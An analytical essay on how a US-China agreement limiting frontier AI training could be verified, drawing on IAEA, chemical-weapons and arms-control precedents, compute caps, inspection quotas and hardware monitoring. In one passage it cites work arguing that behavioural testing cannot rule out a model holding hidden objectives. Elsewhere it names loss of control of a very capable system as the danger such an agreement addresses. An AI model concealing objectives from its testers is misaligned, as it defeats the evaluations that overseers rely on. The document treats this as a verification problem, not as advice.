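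Inspectors have a reason to seek wider access over time, because missing a secret programme would cause a public scandal, while asking for too much would only irritate some diplomats. They will therefore tend to interpret unclear clauses as allowing more access.

If an inspection body expands its checks, the parties may find it hard to reverse the change. For example, if ten parties can amend the treaty only by consensus, and the Director-General starts asking for records that the treaty does not clearly cover, one party that likes the new practice can block an amendment to forbid it. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by giving the United States and China vetoes, so either can stop the body from expanding its checks. But either can also stop the body from doing something that the treaty plainly allows.

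Governments sometimes want a wider mandate themselves, especially for inspections in other countries, and are happy to let officials take the blame for it. The principal-agent account can therefore mislead if one assumes that staff always cause a mandate to grow. The IAEA has had one dispute over growth caused by staff and one over growth caused by governments.

### The IAEA's two disputes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Since the early 1970s these agreements have followed a common model, in which the state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. For about two decades inspectors mainly checked whether declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was in the place listed in the state's records. They paid much less attention to whether declarations were complete, meaning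 that the state had left nothing out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret uranium-enrichment programme, partly at the Tuwaitha complex, where the IAEA had been inspecting declared material for years.

North Korea made the question urgent. Its first declaration, in 1992, did not match the samples inspectors took, which suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the treaty.

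The IAEA's lawyers argued that it had the right to look for undeclared material. They relied on the second paragraph of the model agreement, which gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. Iran later argued that looking for undeclared material went beyond the agreement, as did the American law professor Daniel Joyner. On their reading, the detailed provisions that follow give inspectors tools for declared material only, so a state that has agreed to nothing further has no additional obligations. The text partly supports both sides because it combines a broad statement of purpose with narrow rules on access.

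In March 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the view that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. But it did not give the staff every power they wanted. The staff had separated measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples wherever inspectors had access, from measures that needed new consent from states, such as visits to places with no declared nuclear material. The measures that needed new consent went into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can accept or refuse.

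No international court has ruled on whether the IAEA must look for undeclared nuclear material, but in practice the question is settled. The agency has that duty in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it has good tools for the job only where the government has also chosen to accept the Additional Protocol. Its annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a state with the protocol in force, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a state without it, the agency reports only on declared material.

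The later dispute was about how much discretion the staff should have over inspections. Under the older approach, the type of plant and the quantity of material largely determined how often inspectors came, so they did a great deal of work in Japan, Canada and Germany. Under the state-level concept, the staff look at a country as a whole, work out the routes by which it could obtain bomb material, and concentrate on those. In 2012 Russia, with support from Iran and others, complained that the secretariat had developed the idea without properly consulting the members. Critics feared that staff would treat countries differently on subjective grounds and rely on intelligence supplied by other states.

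Director General Yukiya Amano explained the concept to the Board in a 2013 report and a much fuller one in 2014. He assured members that the concept created no new rights for the agency or duties for states, and he limited the staff to six objective factors, such as a country's fuel cycle and the type of agreement it had signed. The Board took note of the 2014 report but did not vote to approve the concept, and Russia continued to criticise it.

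The critics had a weak case that the agency's legal powers had grown, but a better one that its staff had gained more choice over where to use them. Drafters of an AI mandate could easily overlook this kind of discretion. A closed list might let inspectors examine power records at forty sites, and they could keep to it while visiting one company thirty times and its rival not at all. If the parties care about this, they need to limit the number of visits to each side or publish the grounds on which staff choose sites.

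### From an aim to a checkable claim

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes the US-China dialogue as confidence-building, not arms control. Negotiators who wanted more would have to turn the governments' general aims into statements that evidence can show to be true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls these "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three approaches to checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

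If two governments want "no unsafe race", an inspector cannot report on whether they have achieved it, because the two sides could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it was racing. Scher and colleagues propose thresholds that show how such a goal might be turned into something an inspector can report on.

1. *Choose the danger.* An unsafe race could mean skipping tests, building AI weapons or losing control of a very capable system. Scher and colleagues choose loss of control, and define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.
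2. *Find something to measure.* They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They limit training compute instead.
3. *Set a number.* Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took to train. They call their numbers best guesses.
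4. *Define the unit and the event.* Different number formats give different counts for the same work, so the draft uses whichever of two counts is higher. A training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, which stops a developer from calling the work something else.
5. *Say where the claim applies.* Each party would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

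A claim for inspectors to check could read: "Since the agreement took effect, no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP has taken place at a declared site." They could find evidence that it is false, and both governments would know what counts as a breach.

Each step also drops part of the original aim. A run at 9 × 10²³ FLOP that uses a new algorithm complies with the limit but could still produce a more dangerous model than a run that exceeds it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about technical rules in general. Even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed under a limit, someone must separately show that the limit addresses the danger. A good inspection report would therefore show that the other side had kept to the cap without showing that the race was safe.

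Limiting inspectors to checks "at a declared site" raises a question the IAEA also faced, which is whether they should check that declarations are complete. Baker and colleagues, who adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses, separate checks on declared uses of compute from checks for undeclared ones. The second kind includes accounting for all the chip time at known data centres and checking that nobody has a hidden one. They expect a cheat to exploit whichever part of the system is weakest. If the mandate covers only declared sites, finding hidden ones is left to each party's national technical means, but if it covers the whole territory, inspectors have a reason to ask for access almost anywhere. The IAEA's members argued about this for years because their model agreement had not settled it clearly, and an AI treaty could settle it in a sentence.

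The level of the cap also determines how much the body has to inspect. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. Monthly chip counts would not detect this, so a cap at this level would require a mandate to check continuous records of use. Baker and colleagues consider a much larger scale, with thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That is over a hundred times as many chips as the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared sites. A cap at that scale would exempt most universities and small companies, but it would also leave smaller training runs unchecked, and these become more useful as algorithms improve.

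### Four mandates compared

Compute is the easiest thing to write into a mandate, but the governments might also want the body to check post-training, automated AI research or model releases.

| Mandate over | Example of a checkable claim | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP | Better models from the same compute |
| Post-training | No existing model received more than 10²³ FLOP of further training | Short runs with harmful aims |
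| Automated AI research | A named employee approved every large experiment that an AI agent designed | Approvals given without thought |
| Release | The model took an agreed test and scored below an agreed limit | Dangers the test does not detect, and internal use |

Scher and colleagues include a separate cap on post-training because developers have already trained between 50 and 100 models above their 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Many of these have open weights, so no inspector can stop people from using them, but a cap can make large modifications illegal. Judging by their own figures, the cap would be hard to police. Sixteen H100s would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why they consider 16 chips a tolerable size for an undeclared cluster. At the same speed, the chips would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone with half a million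 dollars of hardware could break it without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

A ban on particular kinds of post-training would cover shorter runs, but the mandate would then have to include inspecting training data and code. A narrower claim might also cover less than it seems to. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data might be checkable even though a rule about all of it is not, because a violation in the last tenth could take very little compute.

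*Automated AI research.* In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, has since recommended that the government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. There is not yet a unit for measuring the pace of automated research. The governments could limit the share of research compute that AI agents control, or require a person to approve each large experiment, as in the table. However, a company could formally comply with either rule while its agents did most of the thinking.

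Scher and colleagues propose an indirect check on dangerous research, whether done by people or by AI. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unlisted method, they would have evidence of forbidden research without having monitored the researchers. This check would miss research that had not yet reached a run of that size, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways of checking such bans in more detail. It concedes that governments could misuse them and that evaders could learn from the research, but argues that the paper itself adds little to either risk. That may be true of one paper, but a standing body with a mandate over what scientists may study would add more to both risks.

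A mandate over release could require tests before a model goes on sale. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong Ting argues that a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive should be rigorously evaluated before release, and that tamper-evident records should be kept afterwards of which model ran and what it did.

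An inspector could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test and that the model scored below the limit, but a mandate to certify the model as safe would require something nobody knows how to establish. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, argues that observing a model's behaviour, however carefully, cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives or that its capabilities stay below a catastrophic level.

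*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. That makes more sense for a domestic auditor than for a rival's inspectors, who would learn how the company runs itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a domestic regulator needs from what a treaty body needs. The two governments could leave company-wide audits to their own auditors and have the joint body check a few claims about large runs. The joint body should still check those claims itself, because self-reporting does not replace outside verification, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also concludes.

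### Whether anyone can count AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject arms control for AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general capability, and that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in inventory. In their view, states really compete over chip time, weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. They want the United States to use strict export controls to deny China the inputs instead. They disclose in a closing note that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this argument, though they also say the argument is not new.

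A mandate to verify that neither side uses AI for cyberattacks would fail, because nobody can tell from a data centre's chips whether a model is writing briefs or phishing emails, and nobody can count copies of the weights.

A cap on training is different, because it limits how a model is made and not how it is later used. Chip time is also easy to count once inspectors have access to the chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want controls on chips, cloud access and hardware already abroad, and officials could not enforce those without knowing where the chips are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* tested several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and found that states could verify many of them without speculative new technology. It estimates that a serious effort to set up verification for rules on AI in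 data centres would take a few years.

Those years are a problem for anyone who wants a treaty soon. The Oxford finding also does not cover small clusters, and Dodge and Hochberg have evidence that controls can be evaded. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. If chips can get past customs officers, some could get past inspectors too. Their deeper objection is that Beijing would cheat while American courts held American companies to the rules. A mandate cannot remove that risk, but it can make cheating more expensive, because a cheater would need a large hidden site.

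### Activity that moves outside the list

A closed list also encourages parties to shift their activity to whatever it leaves out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and other warships above 10,000 tons, and navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons. Governments had to negotiate another treaty, in 1930, to limit those. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers that signed it moved their tests underground.

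AI developers under a cap on training would probably let finished models use more compute on each question. Scher and colleagues already see signs of this in reasoning models, and they think controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training. Their definition of a training run, though broad, does not cover this use of compute, because a developer can run an existing model for as long as it likes without changing its weights.

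The cap would weaken even if nobody tried to evade it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a capability that would have needed 3⁵ × 10²⁴, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the start. To hold capability steady, the cap would also have to fall threefold a year, and after a little over four years it would reach the 10²² FLOP line below which nothing is monitored. A single advance can also cut the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

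A list of approved techniques becomes too strict as the science advances, whereas a list of prohibited activities becomes too lax. Every new method is forbidden until someone approves it, so developers with harmless new methods have to wait. The parties' preference between these errors depends on how dangerous they think the next model will be. Neither Washington nor Beijing currently believes it will be dangerous enough to justify the stricter list, so they would probably choose a list of prohibited activities and accept its gaps.

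### Changing the mandate

The list of what the body may check will soon be useless if it never changes, but if the body can change it alone, a government can't know what it is agreeing to. Earlier treaties suggest having different people approve different kinds of change.

New kinds of checking should need a new agreement. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is the best model, because it let states accept wider inspections without imposing them on states that refused. Under this model, a body with a mandate over training compute could not examine releases until each party had accepted a protocol on releases. The treaty could also state that inspectors do not gain new powers through their practice, however long it continues.

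Numbers and definitions need a quicker route than full amendment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the technical annexes takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. An objection sends it to the full conference. Members first changed the list of chemicals after the March 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, and the additions took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. Two governments could move faster than the convention's 193 members. Under New START, the last big US-Russian nuclear treaty, a joint commission could change technical annexes as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights. An AI commission could use the same test. Lowering a FLOP cap by a factor of ten would plainly affect a company's rights, so that change should go back to the governments.

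The parties could also agree on the changes in advance. For example, the cap could fall to a third of its previous level every January unless both governments decided to hold it, so nobody would have to approve each reduction. The cap would be too high or too low whenever progress ran faster or slower than expected, but both sides would know years ahead what their companies had to plan for.

Someone must still be able to act at once in an emergency. The 30-day limit on emergency changes that Scher and colleagues propose is sensible, with two additions. The treaty should forbid the Director-General from repeating a change on the same facts, since the clause would otherwise allow much the same change to be issued again on the thirty-first day. It should also let an emergency change alter a number but not add a new type of record or site. The Director-General can also exempt whole activities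 from the cap, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine, subject to a veto. These exemptions should have the same 30-day limit, because one for "medicine" could cover a very large general model with a few medical papers in its training data.

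## Limits on what inspectors may see

Once two governments have agreed on what a body may check, they have to decide how much its inspectors may see. To find out whether a training run stayed under a cap, an inspector could read a power meter, open the records of every job on the chips, or sit beside the engineers for a month. Greater access makes cheating harder to hide, but it also exposes information unrelated to the cap.

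### Why some agreements are impossible

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models arms control as a bargain between two states. One could build weapons in secret, and the other can monitor it, offer it concessions, or respond by arming or attacking. Both would gain from a deal that avoids an arms race, but the deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement), and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

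The transparency requirement can be written as an inequality. Suppose that in any year a secret weapons programme has a chance λ of succeeding, costs *k*, and would gain the cheater *G* if it succeeded. Monitors catch a programme that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. The deal saves the two states *S* between them, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if monitors catch the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious. Leaving out the discount that states put on future gains, cheating does not pay if

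[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose λ = 0.1, *k* = 1, *S* = 20 and *G* = 100, in any unit of value. Monitors then need at least a 39% chance of catching a programme each year. If the cheater would gain 200 by succeeding, they need 94%. This matters for AI because American leaders describe the gain from leading on it as enormous. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins".

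The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring. If the host could safely accept inspections that catch at most 60% of programmes, the two states could agree on any detection rate between 39% and 60%. If they need a rate of 94%, they can't make a deal, even if both want one. But Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful except whether a state is cheating. This holds however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Negotiators can therefore make progress by finding checks that reveal less.

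The history Coe and Vaynman cite fits this account. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They agreed to no limits on armies or air forces, because such limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because the Admiralty feared they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. Coe and Vaynman also trace Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s to a fear that the United States would use the inspectors' findings against Saddam Hussein.

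The INF negotiations show how a new method of inspection can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. Its negotiators later proposed intrusive inspection of a single missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the check was good enough.

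Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so the cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevented a deal. Domestic politics also matters. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in her later book that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. The model counts only losses that affect the military balance, but a visit can harm an AI company without harming its government, and the company will lobby against such visits.

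### What an AI laboratory has to protect

Baker and colleagues list models, data and code as the information that verification most needs to protect. A government would add its own military work to that list.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | Checks that come close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Testing a model before release |
| Training methods and code | Get a better model from the same chips | Re-running part of a training run, interviewing engineers |
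| Training data | Copy costly collections, or see which skills the company is building | Looking for banned kinds of post-training |
| Customers' data | Read private conversations and business documents | Checking what the chips that serve customers are doing |
| Military and intelligence work | Learn what an army can do with AI, and where it is weak | Any visit to a data centre that hosts such work |

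Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger of an inspection depends heavily on what else is kept at the site. Verifying a ban on making nuclear material is fairly safe, because the plants are large, few and used for little else, but verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs could take inspectors into many military bases.

AI data centres have some of the same advantages for inspection as nuclear plants, because they are large and civilian companies own most of them. But the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and some of those customers may be armies. Companies could make inspection much safer by doing their largest training runs in buildings that host no customer or military work, though they would lose some flexibility in how they use their chips.

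The two governments would also worry about different things. American companies are ahead, so they have more to lose from a rival seeing their training methods. Chinese companies might worry more about an exact count of their chips, which could reveal how many they had obtained despite American export controls.

### Managed access and confidentiality

Chemical companies had similar fears about their recipes when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its rules are a useful precedent. Member countries first declare their sites. Britain, for example, submits detailed declarations every year on plant sites that work with certain chemicals. Its energy ministry, DESNZ, tells companies that most, but not all, declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains that on a routine visit, the host has up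 to three hours to brief the inspectors, including on what they may not see. The inspectors then have unimpeded access within the limits of their mandate and any agreement negotiated for that site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the most detailed rules on what a host may hide from inspectors, in its part on challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

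In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway. The host may not use these protections to conceal a breach. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method and must not record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation.

Some of these measures would work well in a data centre. The restriction on samples is the most useful, because it lets inspectors use an instrument to learn one fact and nothing else. A device that reported only whether total compute had passed the cap would do the same job as the INF sensor. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, since the computers are what the inspector has come to examine.

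Suppose a company keeps records of 10,000 jobs, removes customers' names, and lets inspectors open 200 that they choose at random. If 2% of the records are false, and a false record is recognisable when opened, the inspectors have a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But if the company has hidden one forbidden training run in one record, they have only a 2% chance of opening it (200 in 10,000). They should therefore make each record's chance of selection proportional to the compute the job used, which makes them much more likely to select a large run.

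The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers what inspectors do with information after the visit. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs and plans that they need for only one plant can stay locked up there. Staff may not pass what they learn about a party to any state, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The organisation must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see that state's confidential information. In serious cases the Director-General can waive an offender's legal immunity, but the organisation itself is not liable for leaks. States may classify the information they supply, according to OPCW (2008).

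These rules would protect an AI company less well than a chemical company. They restrict what inspectors write down and disclose, but a training method can be simple enough to remember, and an expert who understands it can't help using it. Five years would probably be long enough to protect most training methods, but not customers' private data or military secrets. A company that could lose billions would also want someone to be liable for the loss.

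When the parties inspect each other, the inspectors' job is to report to their own government, so a rule against telling any state what they saw would make no sense. Instead, the parties could agree on a standard report form limited to a few numbers and yes-or-no answers, and let the host read each report before it leaves the site.

### How many visits are enough

Agreements can also limit how often inspectors come, as New START did with up to 18 inspections a year. A quota reduces disruption and gives inspectors fewer chances to learn something by accident, but it leaves most sites unvisited in any one year.

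Suppose a country has 40 declared sites, one of them in breach, and inspectors visit ten different sites a year, chosen at random. Their chance of visiting the site in breach in any one year is 25%. If they draw from all 40 sites each year, their chance of visiting it at least once in three years is about 58% (1 − 0.75³). They could raise this to 75% by not repeating a site until they had seen every one, but the operators of a site they had just visited would then know that inspectors would not return until the cycle ended.

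Inspectors may miss the breach even when they visit the guilty site. If they find it with probability *d* on each such visit, their chance of finding it over three years is 1 − (1 − 0.25*d*)³.

| Situation | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit finds the breach | 25% | 58% |
| A visit finds it four times in five | 20% | 49% |
| A visit finds it half the time | 12.5% | 33% |
| The site is undeclared | 0% | 0% |

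A breach may also be over before inspectors arrive. If their visits were spread evenly over the year, they would catch the 116-day training run described earlier in progress only about 8% of the time. Reliable records would solve most of this problem, because inspectors visiting in December could then discover a run that ended in May.

The quota need not treat all sites alike. If only eight of the 40 have enough chips for a run above the cap, ten visits a year would cover them all with two to spare. But inspectors could not ignore the small sites altogether. In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Lisa Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may let several sites with about 5,000 chips each work together on one large run, and they suggest monitoring even relatively small data centres for this reason.

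Inspections also add to what each government can discover for itself. If satellites and intelligence have a 20% chance of revealing the breach in a year, independently of the visits, the combined chance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.80, or 40%. That is slightly more than the 39% needed in the first example but far less than 94%.

Quotas do not help with undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves from the factory onwards, rather than rely on finding secret data centres. AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip producers' records with the compute each country has declared. This is a sensible approach because few companies make advanced chips, but it leaves a margin of error. If a country had two million advanced chips and the count were wrong by 1%, 20,000 chips could be unaccounted for, twice as many as that 116-day run used.

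### Checks that reveal less, and how ready they are

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately, provided the host lets them in. They rate most of the more technical methods as years away, but argue that physical access can often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues similarly found human methods the most ready to use, in a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

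Their scheme has six layers. Three rely on people:

- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence work

The other three rely on equipment:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the network connecting the chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use

Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. They call the layers largely independent. That seems too hopeful for the human layers, since a small group of loyal engineers could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by keeping quiet. Engineers in a country that punishes informers also have less reason to come forward. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the equipment until researchers have made substantial progress.

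Inspectors could check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The company would declare the program, data and compute it used, and save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and compare the results. They would have to do this on computers that both governments trust not to leak the company's methods, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also treat protection against deliberately misleading code and data as an open problem.

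The declared work must then account for all of the chips' time. In a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors could confirm 95% of those, the remaining 4.4 million would allow about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. That gap would be tolerable under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would leave room for fifteen illegal runs under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that the MIRI draft proposes.

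Some chips, including some sold by Nvidia, can run a program in a protected area that keeps its contents secret from the computer's operator. If both governments approved the testing program beforehand, one could use such a chip to test the other's model without seeing its weights, and could later confirm that the company was selling the same model. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips would be secure against a well-resourced state. They also warned that running a test securely does not make it more informative.

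*Monitoring inside the data centre.* Engineers could limit how much data passes between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might communicate quickly with each other but slowly with the rest of the building. They could still be used to answer customers' questions, but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought it would take only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would suit a data centre that a company had declared would only run finished models.

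*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates methods like these on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now, but only for that provider's customers |
| Power measurement | That a large cluster is running | Deployable now for rough detection |
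| Software that classifies jobs | Which jobs are AI training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Whether a run stayed under the cap | Needs research, with no working prototype |

Job classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them. No published study has measured how often other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, is mistaken for AI training in power readings. Existing Nvidia chips count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to produce evidence that a foreign government would trust.

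The most useful tools for a treaty are therefore the least mature. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that a secure processor to monitor an AI chip could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed such designs as needing research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips have the feature. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the tools would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then more countries may make chips, which would make it harder to require every factory to build in the tools.

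### Can anyone verify, and do secrets leak anyway?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify," Broadband Breakfast reported. He was more optimistic in 2025, when he was playing down the smuggling of American chips. He argued that server racks weigh two tons, so it is "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be," according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*.

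The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, because knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. But Sacks may have conceded more in the earlier one than he meant to. If officials can confirm where the racks are, they can work out the maximum amount of training possible there. His later claim is therefore a weak argument against a cap on very large runs, provided that inspectors can get in.

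In AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety propose whole-lab inspection. They accept that technology for protecting secrets during inspection is not yet robust, but think governments can do without it. They say that giving inspectors broad access would do little harm to secrecy, because states can already steal most of the labs' secrets. Employees change jobs and share ideas widely inside their companies, and foreign governments can recruit insiders or break into networks. On this view, if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up by theft.

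American accusations against China support part of this argument. In April testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) described Chinese cyber operations as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, alongside buying data from brokers and collecting it in transit. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". China denies wrongdoing and accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly in AI.

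But the accusations also suggest that American AI companies still have secrets worth stealing. The White House and the companies say that Chinese firms have covertly used American models to improve their own, a practice known as distillation. A distiller asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which transfers some of its abilities but not its weights or training method. Firms that already had the weights would have much less reason to distil the model. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the same hearing that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at the leading AI companies, which suggests that it does not already have what it wants.

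If a rival has a probability *p* of getting a certain secret within a year anyway, and inspectors with full access would certainly learn it, the expected extra loss from inspection is (1 − *p*) times the secret's value. Choussat and Khoja's argument depends on *p* being close to 1 for most secrets. The evidence shows only that *p* is well above zero, and it may differ greatly between a widely discussed training technique and the weights of an unreleased model. McMaster's complaint also implies that better security could lower *p*, which would make the loss from inspection larger than it looks today.

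A compute cap would make some secrets more valuable. Companies would have to compete by using their limited compute more efficiently, and an inspector who learned a better training method could help engineers back home build a stronger model without breaking the cap. Whole-lab inspection is therefore riskiest under the kind of agreement it is meant to enforce. It would make more sense alongside a pause that also stopped research into better methods, since a new method would then have little legal use.

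To check a cap on large training runs, the two governments could start with chip counts, meters and randomly chosen job records, and keep inspectors away from weights and code. These measures would not be enough to check a ban on automated AI research. To do that soon, the governments would have to accept something close to whole-lab inspection and the leaks that came with it.

Choussat and Khoja expect that the political will for such access could appear suddenly, after a shock. The inequality above shows that a shock might matter as much as better technology, because a deal would save both governments more if they came to see the race itself as dangerous. In the harder example, where successful cheating gains 200, doubling *S* from 20 to 40 cuts the required chance of detection from 94% to 42%. That is below the 60% that the host could safely accept, so a deal would become possible without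 any new way of inspecting.

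## Promises not to intervene

Non-intervention undertakings are meant to restrict what inspectors and their governments do with their access, since limits on access only determine what inspectors see. The undertakings combine at least four separate promises, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who can rely on it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
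| Inspectors will not direct or hamper the work | The inspectors and whoever employs them | The host government, and through it the company | At once, because the company's staff would see it |
| What inspectors learn will serve no other purpose | The inspectors, the body and every government that reads their reports | The inspected party and its companies | Late or never, usually through a leak |
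| Nobody will use the body to meddle in a party's internal affairs | Every party, and the body's own staff | Every other party | In the open, though the parties may dispute what counts as meddling |
| Nobody will obstruct inspectors, blind another party's satellites or sabotage its AI projects | Every party | Every other party, and the inspectors | At once for a locked gate, but sabotage can look like a fault |

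### Not directing or hampering the work

The IAEA has the most detailed rules on how inspectors should behave. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both its early safeguards rules from the 1960s and INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s. Paragraph 4 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development and to avoid "undue interference" in its peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in the running of facilities. The word "undue" implies that every inspection interferes to some degree.

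Under paragraph 87, inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and must ask the operator to carry out any operation they need. Under paragraph 82, a state that thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular plants can demand consultations. A state can also reject inspectors and send its own officials along on visits, but those officials must not delay the inspectors. If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

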